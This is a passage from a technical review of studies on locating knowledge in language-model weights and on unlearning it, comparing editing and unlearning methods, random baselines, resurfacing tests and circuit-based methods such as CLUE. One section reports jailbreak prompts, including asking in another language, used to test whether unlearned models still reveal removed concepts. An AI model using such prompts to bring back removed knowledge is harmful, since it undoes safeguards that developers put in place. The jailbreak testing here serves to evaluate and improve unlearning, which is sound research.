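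When edits moved every athlete in a sport to golf, most methods performed about equally, though editing the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. This is plausible because a single change at the extraction stage, from "basketball" to "golf", could cover every basketball player, whereas an edit to only 16 athletes has to distinguish them from other players of the same sport.

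Research on other editing methods also suggests that edits take effect when a fact is read out. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful edits with failed ones and finds that attention in the middle and later layers mostly promotes the new answer in the successful ones. An edit that works this way could easily leave the lookup of the old answer intact.

### Relearning and the random-MLP baseline

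To test for resurfacing, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and then asked about the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. On CounterFact, the models recovered no more than 7% after any of the edits, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

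The random baselines weaken the case for the lookup layers on resistance to relearning. Guo and colleagues describe random MLPs, random components, all MLPs and the whole model as competitive, although the lookup layers remained best. The output-based selections did strikingly badly. A selection can apparently resist relearning fairly well even if nobody has identified the lookup stage, as long as it doesn't concentrate on the wrong components.

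Eleven MLPs drawn at random from the 42 in Gemma-2-9B would include about three lookup layers on average, while attribution patching selected the equivalent of one. In the CounterFact test from the first version, even editing random components, a mixture of heads and MLPs, left fewer old answers in multiple choice than editing those chosen by attribution patching (65.1% against 94.4%).

Editing the lookup layers outperforms editing random MLPs more clearly in the multiple-choice tests, where it beats every baseline in all four editing tasks, by a wide margin on CounterFact. However, the random-MLP edits used the learning rate tuned for the lookup layers, which may not have suited them.

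Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose sport they had not changed, then used the probes to read the edited athletes' sports from the edited models. After output-based edits, the probes recovered the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers. After lookup edits, they recovered it least and detected the new sport in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, though, editing random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model was again competitive with lookup edits.

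The probe results partly follow from the design. The researchers had chosen the lookup layers for athletes because probes began to succeed there, and an edit to later layers cannot change what earlier layers compute at the same token. The results confirm that old information remains in the layers before an output-based edit, but the multiple-choice and relearning tests address more directly whether anyone can extract it.

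### Single vectors that encode a concept

Guo and colleagues changed whole layers. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for knowledge in single weight vectors. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum,

o = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ,

where each v is a fixed vector of weights and each m is the activation of the corresponding neuron. Multiplying a vector v by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one vector in LLaMA 2 7B, the top tokens included "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand". Hong and colleagues call such a vector a concept vector.

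LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B, the two models in the study, each have 352,256 candidate vectors. The researchers discarded 30% with a simple score, used GPT-4 to rate the specificity of each remaining vector's top 200 tokens, and reviewed the highest-rated vectors by hand. They added random noise to each vector and kept it only if the model's answers about its concept changed much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 vectors, which form a benchmark called ConceptVectors.

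They used the benchmark to check whether unlearning methods change these vectors. The table shows results for LLaMA. Overlap compares a vector's top tokens before and after unlearning, where 1 means the list is unchanged. The other columns give BLEU scores, which measure how closely the model's answers match the wording of those it gave before unlearning. A good method has a low score on the target concept and a high one on unrelated concepts.

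| Method | What it does | Overlap | Target concept | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Trains against text about the concept while limiting change on other text | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer text about something else | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU, enhanced | Disrupts activations near the concept vector's layer | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
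| MEMIT, maximum entropy | Edits four layers to suppress the old answers | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | Adds noise to the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference and DPO changed the model's answers a lot but barely changed the concept vector. Another training method did the same even when Hong and colleagues restricted it to the MLP output weights, which contain all the concept vectors. These methods may have removed other traces of the concept, but they left almost intact at least one component that the noise test had shown to matter.

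Ablating the concept vector with Needle left a target score of 0.53 in LLaMA and 0.33 in OLMo, so the answers kept much of their original wording. Hong and colleagues' conclusion that ablating the vector directly removes the associated knowledge is therefore too strong for the average result. The vector does matter, since ablating a random vector leaves a score close to 1. But the researchers also say that other parameters probably encode the concept too and that one vector isn't enough for complete erasure. Needle thus makes an omission error, though it has the advantage of including little that other concepts need.

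That strength comes partly from how the vectors were selected. The researchers kept only vectors whose damage was selective, and they checked this with the same questions they used in the behavioral evaluation. According to Hong and colleagues' appendix, the main Needle runs also combined the noise with gradient ascent, which trains the model against text about the concept, so Needle is not a pure ablation. And a low BLEU score doesn't always mean clean forgetting. After Needle, the model answered one question about Harry Potter with a long string of the letter R.

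The other methods' low scores on unrelated concepts may partly reflect how a model represents its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the model, keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed. Models whose representations overlapped less had better trade-offs between forgetting and retention with all three algorithms.

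### Prompts that bring the concept back

Hong and colleagues then tested the unlearned models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They used ten LLaMA concepts whose vectors encode more of the concept than average. After unlearning with gradient difference, the mean activation of the concept vectors was 2.14 on ordinary questions. Five of the six jailbreaks raised it to between 2.54 and 3.51, and the sixth, asking in another language, lowered it to 1.26.

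The researchers interpret this as the attacks reactivating knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The vectors were still available, but the same five attacks also raised the activation in the original model, from 2.50 to between 2.83 and 4.02, so the increase is not specific to unlearned models.

The answers are better evidence. On the ten LLaMA concepts, Needle kept the target score under attack at or below 0.05, while unrelated concepts scored 0.7 to 0.8. At similar retention, the other methods left target scores more than 0.4 higher. In OLMo, MEMIT could do better than Needle. Hong and colleagues attribute this to some concepts being spread over several vectors. MEMIT changes about 44,000 vectors for each concept, while Needle targets one, so a broader intervention can still work when the explanation omits some of the relevant vectors.

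The two studies also look for knowledge at different depths. In Llama 3 8B, Guo and colleagues placed the lookup of an athlete's sport in layers 2 to 8. Hong and colleagues took LLaMA 2's concept vectors from layers 12 to 27, because vectors in early layers tended to correspond to general topics or grammar when converted into words. Both findings may be correct, since the models and the kinds of knowledge differ. But a method that reads vectors as words will tend to miss knowledge stored in a form that only later layers convert into words. Some concept vectors may come into play later in recall than the lookup layers, and ablating those could leave an earlier source of the same knowledge intact.

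## Unlearning when the storage location is known

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues had an independent record of where training had stored the knowledge they targeted. If unlearning fails in such a study, the localization may be wrong, or right but unhelpful. In three other studies, researchers avoided this problem by writing new facts into weights they chose, so they knew exactly where the facts were stored.

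A record of this kind covers only storage. Other weights that the model needs to recall the fact can lie outside the chosen set.

### Published methods against random selection

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three published localization methods on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Their forget set was 10% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method ranked the models' MLP value vectors by their relevance to the forget set, and the researchers then trained only the top 10% of these vectors. Hong and colleagues looked for concepts in the same kind of weight vector.

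The Activations method favors vectors that contribute strongly to the MLP's output on the forget set. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradients are large on the forget set and point in a different direction from their gradients on the retain set. WAGLE scores each weight by its estimated contribution to forgetting, minus a penalty for interfering with retention. In all three cases, the unlearning itself used negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely than in the original model.

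Longer unlearning usually removes more of the forget set but also more of everything else, so a method can look good because its developers stopped at a favorable moment. Lee and colleagues therefore compared whole trade-off curves between forgetting and retention, measuring both with extraction strength. If the model needs the first k tokens of an n-token answer before it can complete the rest correctly, extraction strength is 1 − k/n. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Forget strength is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength is the average extraction strength on the retain set.

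To draw a curve, they unlearned until forget strength was close to 1, then mixed the weights from before and after unlearning:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and plotted each mixture's retain strength against its forget strength. A larger area under the curve means the model loses less of the retain set for a given amount of forgetting. They also recorded forget quality when the model's general utility had fallen to 95% of its original value. Forget quality is a TOFU score for how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forget set, and values closer to zero are better.

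| Selection | Area, Llama | Forget quality, Llama | Area, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection was best on every measure. The result held up fairly well in follow-up tests on Llama. WAGLE's area was better by 0.005 when the researchers selected 5% of the vectors, and by the same amount when they replaced NPO with RMU, but its forget quality was worse both times. The researchers had also adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to value vectors, although neither method was designed for them. When they ran WAGLE on individual weights, as its developers had, random selection was again slightly better. However, that version selects 80% of the weights, so any two selections overlap heavily and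 their areas can't differ much.

### Facts trained into chosen vectors

These methods might lose to random selection because they find the wrong vectors. Lee and colleagues ruled this out with a second experiment.

1. They trained a model on the retain set only, updating all the weights. This model is the ideal outcome of unlearning, because it has never seen the forget set.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, updating only those vectors.
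3. They picked another 10% from outside the first selection. They then unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once in the correct vectors (the oracle) and once in the others.

The oracle's localization is perfect by construction. The alternative is as wrong as a selection of that size can be, because it includes only vectors in which training did not store the facts.

The table shows the average area under the trade-off curve over five runs. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that puts more weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

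| Objective | Llama, correct vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, correct vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Including forget quality, there were 16 comparisons. The oracle had the better average in nine and the other vectors in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. Five runs are too few to rule out a difference, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007, less than the usual variation between runs, so any benefit from the correct location is probably small. A repeat with synthetic personal records gave 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for the other vectors (p = 0.44).

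Hase and colleagues had shown that one localization method does not predict where fact edits succeed. The result here is stronger in one respect because it concerns the true location rather than a method's estimate of it.

### How the wrong vectors can cancel a fact

Editing the wrong value vectors can remove a fact because an MLP's output is the sum of all its value vectors, weighted by their activations. Take a layer with two neurons and the output m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, and suppose that training stored a fact by adding d to v₁. On a forget-set prompt with activations (2, 1), the stored fact adds 2d to the output. Subtracting d from v₁ removes this 2d, and so does subtracting 2d from v₂.

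The two repairs have different effects on other prompts. With activations (1, 3), the repair to v₁ leaves no net change in the output, while the repair to v₂ leaves a net change of d − 6d = −5d. In a real model, training can spread the correction over thousands of vectors and search for a combination that has little effect on the retain set. Lee and colleagues tested this by training Llama's MLP outputs to match those of the model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the other vectors produced about as close a match as changing the correct ones.

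Changing v₁ removes what training stored there, while changing v₂ leaves d in place and adds something that cancels it. After a change to v₂, the fact might therefore come back if later training undid that change. Lee and colleagues measured their models only immediately after unlearning, so their results don't show whether the location of the change makes the fact more or less likely to return.

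### Personal data in scattered weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did test resurfacing. For their testbed, also called LACUNA, they further trained two models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with the details of synthetic people. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers. Training on text about a group's members updated only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text updated all the weights.

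The forget set comes from three of the groups, so the correct location, or forget mask, covers 15% of the eligible weights. These weights are shared components because they also learned from ordinary text. The researchers tried masks of 1% and 2% per group, but the models failed to memorize enough of the profiles.

Unlike value vectors, the chosen weights are scattered individually across the model. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized about as well, but they kept the scattered version because it makes no assumptions about a model's architecture. Because the weights are scattered, no explanation in terms of heads, neurons or layers could describe their location. For example, about 15% of the weights in any column a method selects from an MLP's output matrix will be in the forget mask.

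### Localization precision as LACUNA measures it

Boglioni and colleagues measure localization precision by giving every weight a score, such as how much it changed during unlearning or how far it moved back toward its value before the profiles were added. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget mask scores higher than a random weight from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They tried several scores for each method and reported the highest precision, so a low value is unlikely to be due to a poor choice of score.

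The measure combines omission and inclusion. Suppose an unlearning method changes a share a of the weights in the mask and a share b of the weights outside it, all by the same amount. If ties count as half,

precision = ½ + (a − b)/2.

A method that changes half of the mask and nothing else has a precision of 0.75, and so does a method that changes the whole mask and half of all the other weights. The first makes an omission error that leaves half of the stored data's weights untouched, while the second makes an inclusion error that changes more than 40% of the eligible weights unnecessarily.

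The researchers compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to weights in the forget mask. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference. AlphaEdit edits a few early and middle layers while trying to protect other facts. MemFlex restricts training to the modules it selects.

The table shows the results for email addresses. "Match" is the percentage of answer tokens that the model still gets right. It should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. The benchmark columns show the average change on four general tests, in percentage points.

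| Method | Precision, 1B | Forget match, 1B | Retain match, 1B | Benchmarks, 1B | Forget match, 7B | Benchmarks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +1.0 | 37.1 | +0.6 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −2.9 | 1.6 | −1.9 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −9.0 | 9.8 | −18.7 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.3 | 1.6 | −1.9 |

The oracle's high precision is expected, because it could not change anything outside the mask. The near-chance results of the other methods are also expected, because the gradient at a weight depends on how the model's output would respond if that weight changed now, not on whether earlier training stored something there.

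### Forgetting without precision

The result most favorable to the oracle was for email addresses in the 1B model, where it forgot the most and did little damage. The oracle was compared with MemFlex in both models on four kinds of data (email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licenses). MemFlex's precision was about 0.5 in all eight comparisons, yet its forget match was lower than the oracle's or within 0.3 points of it in every case except email addresses in the 1B model. For phone numbers, SimNPO also forgot more than the oracle, with a forget match of 1.7% against 6.3% in the 1B model and 1.1% against 11.0% in the 7B model.

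OracleGrad's advantage is clearer in what the models retained. When the forget set was email addresses, the 1B model still got 98% of the retain tokens right after MemFlex, but its average probability for the full retain answers was only 1.7%, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad. SimNPO kept the retain answers but lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points for every kind of data. OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

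The retention test was fairly lenient because the forget and retain sets always contained different kinds of data. The researchers chose this setup after some methods did poorly at forgetting one person's email address while keeping another's. The results therefore don't show whether even the oracle can forget some data while keeping other data of the same kind.

### Resurfacing

To test for resurfacing, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on other people's details and counted how many forget-set profiles the models revealed. For email addresses, many profiles came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. We would expect this if OracleGrad had removed the stored data and the other methods had only canceled its effect.

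The pattern did not hold for every kind of data. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted resurfacing as well as OracleGrad did, even though SimNPO's precision was near chance. After MemFlex, the 7B model revealed no phone numbers. SimNPO's resistance may come partly from the general damage it did, since a model that has lost other abilities may also recover less. Mostly the same profiles came back after SimNPO and OracleGrad, which suggests that some data is hard to remove with either method, but this overlap is based on only a few profiles.

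Shilov, Cloud and colleagues' *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) provides clearer evidence that removal from a known location can last. They trained a small model (254 million parameters) on Wikipedia and let articles labeled as biology update only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They trained on some other articles with these components switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set these components' weights to zero.

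The model needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to reach the level of a model that had learned it normally. A model from which RMU had removed biology needed 50. A model that had never seen biology or closely related articles also needed 350, so zeroing the known location was about as durable as never teaching the subject. However, the experiment didn't test the same method at other locations, and its training prepared the whole network for the later removal, so it doesn't show that an imprecise intervention would fail in an ordinary model.

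Where an update falls may matter for a reason unrelated to storage. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that the gradient at a weight is proportional to the activation it receives as input. If that input is active on the forget set but silent on the retain set, further training on the retain set can hardly move the weight, so a change made there will survive. They score an update by

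cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where D contains the squared weight changes, and F and R estimate how important each weight is for the forget set and the retain set. The cosine measures how closely two patterns line up, regardless of their size.

Across 30 unlearned models, those with higher scores recovered less after further training on both sets (rank correlation −0.78). The overall distance the weights had moved was a weaker predictor (−0.36). Without a pruning method that the researchers had designed on the same principle, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score separates pruning from ordinary fine-tuning much better than it ranks the fine-tuning methods, so part of the correlation probably reflects the difference between pruning and fine-tuning.

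This mechanism can't explain the oracle's advantage in LACUNA. The masks there are random, so weights inside and outside them receive the same inputs. If the advantage comes from the location, the more likely reason is that the oracle undid what training had stored.

### The missing random mask

Boglioni and colleagues report OracleGrad only on the correct mask. They did not run gradient difference on a random mask of the same size or on the whole model. Without these controls, any of at least three differences from SimNPO might explain OracleGrad's results: it changes the correct weights, it can change only 15% of the eligible weights, and it uses a different objective.

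The limit on how much could change could well explain the smaller damage, as in CircuitKIT's fine-tuning experiment, where a random selection of components also protected general ability. The objectives were also weighted differently. In the 1B model, SimNPO's forget term had 300 times the weight of its retain term, while OracleGrad's had five times the weight. These ratios are not directly comparable because the terms have different scales, but the weighting could easily have affected what each model kept.

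*SalUn* makes an image classifier unlearn a class by changing only the weights with large gradients on that class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, changing the same number of randomly chosen weights gave statistically equivalent results, with a mean difference of 0.6 percentage points. On the more varied CIFAR-100, the results were noisier, but SalUn's choice of weights still had no consistent advantage. The same may not be true of LACUNA, but without a comparison to randomly chosen weights, its results can't establish that precision made the difference.

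### When storage does not decide where to intervene

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask whether the place that stores a fact is the best place to unlearn it. They wrote each synthetic fact into Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's original weights or a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices that people often train instead of the original weights. A localization score then identified which set of weights held each fact, with an AUROC of 0.981. AUROC is the same kind of probability as LACUNA's precision, so 0.981 is close to perfect.

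They unlearned 36 facts with NPO in each set of weights, using about 6 million editable parameters each time. LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36. Unlearning a fact in the set that stored it gave the better result in only 17 cases (47%).

LoRA's success made a result near 50%, such as this 47%, almost unavoidable. The AUROC is consistent with 18 facts being stored in each set of weights. In that case, a rule of always unlearning a fact where it is stored would choose the original weights 18 times, although they won only once. However accurate the localization, the rule could be right only 17 or 19 times, depending on where the one exception was stored. The experiment shows that where a fact is stored can matter much less than how well a set of weights responds to training. It doesn't show whether knowing the storage location would help someone choose among weights of the same kind,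 which is the choice that Lee and colleagues tested.

### Scoring the update instead of the location

Qian and colleagues propose ranking weights by what an unlearning step would do to them. They divide the editable weights into groups, each of which is one column of an MLP's output matrix (a single value vector). For each group they estimate four effects of a small step of the chosen unlearning objective, using gradients from the original model:

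- F, the predicted gain in forgetting
- R, the predicted damage to the retain set
- P, the predicted damage to other behavior that they want to protect
- N, the predicted change on neutral text

The Intervention Score of a group is then

(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A column with F = 4, R = 1, P = 2 and N = 0.5 scores about 4. If R were 3 instead, the score would fall to 2. The score subtracts only the larger kind of damage, and it gives no credit for a predicted improvement on the retain set.

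Unlike a localization score, this score penalizes a shared component for the damage that changing it would do, even if the component stores the fact. However, the division can favor columns that do almost nothing. A column with F = 0.1, no predicted damage and N = 0.01 scores about 10, well above the column that would contribute 40 times as much forgetting, unless ε is large enough. The estimates also hold only for small steps from the original model, so the method includes an optional check late in training that can replace up to 10% of the selected columns.

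The ranking depends heavily on the objective. On a dataset derived from TOFU, the columns selected for NPO and for SimNPO overlapped by only about a quarter.

### Results that change with the data and the seed

Qian and colleagues score each method by its forgetting gain minus its collateral damage. On the TOFU-derived data, their full method had the higher average in 19 of 20 comparisons with other ways of selecting columns. But its lead over random selection was only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO, and the averages combine results from separate sets of runs. Random selection beat a control called Storage, which selects columns by a localization score, by 0.028 with NPO and 0.155 with SimNPO. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' findings.

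The order was reversed on LACUNA's 7B model, where Storage scored 5.84 against 5.11 for random selection with NPO, and 1.49 against 1.04 with SimNPO. Every column contains nearly the same share of the forget mask, so the columns Storage picked must have been useful for some reason other than containing more of the weights that hold the data.

Qian and colleagues' Intervention Score method won all six of its direct comparisons on LACUNA with NPO and SimNPO. But with gradient difference, five of the eight competing methods had a higher average. The best of them, Projected Causal, which is based on causal localization, averaged 109.7, compared with 102.6 for Intervention Score. Most of the gap came from birth cities, where Intervention Score trailed all eight competitors by 6 to 28 points.

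With birth cities excluded, their method led Projected Causal by 0.01. When they repeated these runs with new random seeds, it trailed by 0.86. Individual runs varied far more. On driver's licenses, one method was 17 points ahead with one seed, and the other was 10 points ahead with another. Three seeds for each kind of data are too few to show which method is better. The late check could not do worse than leaving the selection alone, because it tries the alternatives to the end and keeps whichever scores best.

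The objective also changed the order of the other methods. Projected Causal ranked first of ten with NPO and eighth with SimNPO. If one location were the right place to unlearn a fact, we would expect a more stable ranking.

### Comparing the three studies

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues | Qian and colleagues, controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known location | 10% of value vectors | Scattered weights, 15% of those eligible | LoRA adapter or original weights |
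| Unlearning objective | The same in both locations | Gradient difference for the oracle, others elsewhere | NPO in both locations |
| Comparison location | Equal number of other vectors | No random mask | The other set of weights |
| Outcome | Trade-off between forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention, general ability, resurfacing | Forgetting minus collateral damage |
| Benefit of the correct location | None detected | Large for some measures, but the cause is unclear | Far smaller than the benefit of using LoRA |

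The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All of them indicate that a model can forget a fact without changes to the weights that store it, at least when forgetting is measured straight after unlearning. Lee and colleagues have the strongest evidence, because they varied only the location and kept the objective and the number of vectors the same. LACUNA's results for MemFlex also support this.

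The two studies disagree mainly about side effects. Lee and colleagues found that targeting the correct location did not improve the trade-off between unlearning and retention, whereas LACUNA's oracle did much less damage than SimNPO. Different controls could explain this, since the oracle was also the only method limited to 15% of the eligible weights. Granularity might contribute too. When a fact is stored in whole value vectors, training can easily cancel it elsewhere in the model, and it is unclear whether this is equally easy when the fact is stored in scattered single weights.

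The case that the correct location matters is strongest for resurfacing. Only Boglioni and colleagues tested resurfacing in a model with a known storage location and several competing methods, and their positive result is mainly for email addresses. An experiment like Lee and colleagues', followed by further training, would be more informative than either study alone.

### Omission and inclusion in a known mask

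None of these studies tests the two errors separately by starting from a correct mask and either removing some of the correct weights or adding spurious ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the alternative region omits every correct weight and contains only spurious ones, so both errors occur together. The ordinary methods in LACUNA differ from the oracle in too many ways to isolate the effect of either error.

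Shilov and colleagues come closest, but they varied errors in the labels on the training data. Before removing Spanish from a bilingual model, they trained it with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled, so that this text could update any weight. In the largest model they tested this way, with 64 million parameters, zeroing the weights designated for Spanish left no more than about 2% of what the model could have learned from the unlabeled text. Even without a label, Spanish text tended to update the weights that already handled Spanish. When a label is missing, training can still store the knowledge in the right place, but when a finished explanation omits a place where knowledge is stored, nothing later moves that knowledge into the weights that get zeroed.

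In Lee and colleagues' experiments, replacing every correct vector with a wrong one made no detectable difference to the trade-off between forgetting and retention. So neither omission nor inclusion can have a large effect on that trade-off unless the two cancel, which seems unlikely across four objectives and two models. Omission could well be the more harmful error for resurfacing, because the omitted weights keep what training stored in them, but nobody has measured the two errors separately.

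## Unlearning with sparse and dense circuits

One way to measure the harm from omissions is to run the same unlearning method with circuits that leave out more or less of the model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *CLUE*, where they varied how many of a model's connections their circuits contained and measured how much the model forgot. Their method builds on the group's earlier account of how components combine, which also explains why the same omission can ruin one intervention and not affect another.

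### AND, OR and ADDER structure

Suppose components X, Y and Z all feed a component R, which produces the behavior. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways these inputs can combine. In an AND structure, R works only if X, Y and Z are all active, so removing any one breaks the behavior. In an OR structure, R works as long as at least one is active, so the behavior survives until all three are removed. In an ADDER structure, R's output is the sum of each input's separate contribution.

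Now suppose that an explanation names X and Y but omits Z.

| Structure | Behavior with only X and Y active | Behavior left after ablating X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0% | 0% |
| OR | 100% | 100% |
| ADDER, equal contributions | 67% | 33% |

When the goal is to remove the behavior, the omission is harmless in the AND structure, because ablating X alone is enough. In the OR structure, removal fails because Z keeps R working at full strength. Faithfulness ranks the two explanations in the wrong order for this purpose, giving the OR explanation a perfect score and the AND explanation zero.

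When someone wants to keep a behavior, the opposite omission does the harm. If the explanation of an AND structure omits Z, an engineer may change Z, assuming this is safe, and break the behavior. In an OR structure, changing Z does no harm as long as X or Y stays intact.

An OR structure is like the backup component G in the invented model, except that all its branches can be active from the start, as in Mueller's example of overdetermination.

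### Finding every branch of an OR

Chen and colleagues test connections both by removing them one at a time and by restoring them one at a time. They label a connection OR if only restoration finds it, as with A and G in the invented model, and ADDER if both tests find it. They label it AND if only removal finds it, because restoring a single input of an AND can't bring R back.

The test used a toy transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. If x is the sum of the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, then ReLU(x − 1) acts as an AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) acts as an OR. ACDC and Edge Pruning, which search by removal, found both heads of the AND but only one head of the OR. Which one they found depended on the search order or the starting values. EAP found neither head of the OR, because it estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place.

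The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER input but only one input of each OR. Pruning for faithfulness therefore drops the other inputs to each OR, just as it drops backups. The smallest circuit whose ablation does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER input but only one input of each AND.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks. Circuits found by the two-way search were about as faithful as those found by removal alone, but ablating them damaged the behavior more. In the indirect-object circuit, the OR connections mostly came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND connections usually joined heads with different roles.

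This is good evidence that the usual search omits redundant branches. The labels on individual connections are less certain, because they depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the restoration circuit is much larger than the removal circuit, it will include weaker ADDER connections that the removal circuit lacks, and these will be mislabeled as OR. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping the two circuits about the same size.

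### From two circuits to three groups

CLUE, short for Conflict-guided Localization for LLM Unlearning framEwork, uses these structures to decide which components to change.

1. Edge Pruning finds a forget circuit, which reproduces the model's original answers on the forget set, and a retain circuit, which does the same for the retain set. The two-way search then labels the structures within each.
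2. Each component gets a logical variable, with 1 meaning "keep" and 0 meaning "change", and each structure becomes a set of clauses. ADDER inputs count as OR in the forget circuit, because erasing the whole sum requires changing all of them. They count as AND in the retain circuit, because preserving the whole sum requires keeping all of them.
3. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make all the clauses true, searches for an assignment that turns the forget circuit off and leaves the retain circuit on.
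4. The researchers train the resulting groups of components with different losses.

With Φ_f and Φ_r as the clauses for the two circuits, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the solver receives

Φ = Φ_f ∧ Φ_r ∧ ¬output_f ∧ output_r.

Suppose the forget circuit is X OR Y and the retain circuit is Y AND Z. Turning off the forget circuit requires changing both X and Y, but preserving the retain circuit requires keeping both Y and Z. X therefore goes into the forget group, Z into the retain group, and Y, which can't be both changed and kept, into the conflict group.

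A forget circuit and a retain circuit can share components without conflict. If the forget circuit is X AND Y and the retain circuit is X OR Y, the solver can change either component and keep the other.

The conflict group consists of shared components, to the extent that the two circuits are correct. The paper calls the members of each group neurons, but it defines the parts of its circuits as MLPs and the query, key and value matrices of each attention head. In the published version, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the group members nodes.

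Training has two stages. The first updates only the forget group for one epoch (one pass through the data), using only the forget loss. The second updates only the conflict group for five epochs, using both a forget loss and a retain loss. The forget loss is preference optimization (PO), which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a refusal, such as "I don't know".

The logic assumes that changing a component removes its contribution, but training can also leave a route intact and outweigh it with changes elsewhere, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments. An omitted OR branch that would make ablation fail therefore won't necessarily make unlearning by training fail, at least when the model is tested immediately afterwards.

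### Results on three unlearning tasks

Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks (WMDP Cyber) and biological weapons (WMDP Bio) in Zephyr-7B-beta, and on toxic responses (PKU-SafeRLHF) in LLaMA 2 7B. They paired each forget set with four retain sets, one at a time, which covered pronouns (Winogrande), the sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and logical expressions (Bool).

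The table averages the results over the four retain sets. Forgetting is the percentage of wrong answers on the forget set. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses would score about 75% on forgetting. "Retained task" is accuracy on the test questions of the retain set, and "other tasks" is average accuracy on a range of general tests. PO here trains all the weights at once. DEPN selects neurons by their gradients, and WAGLE selects weights as described in the previous section.

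| Measure | Original model | PO | DEPN | WAGLE | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, forgetting | 44.5% | 68.1% | 70.6% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Cyber, retained task | 67.9% | 49.7% | 60.9% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Cyber, other tasks | 62.4% | 37.0% | 40.6% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| Bio, forgetting | 35.5% | 61.6% | 61.3% | 61.2% | 63.2% |
| Bio, retained task | 67.9% | 39.3% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 72.9% |
| Bio, other tasks | 62.4% | 38.3% | 45.1% | 45.5% | 47.6% |
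| SafeRLHF, forgetting | 29.4% | 62.4% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 68.0% |
| SafeRLHF, retained task | 72.9% | 32.2% | 59.5% | 60.8% | 76.4% |
| SafeRLHF, other tasks | 66.4% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 44.6% |

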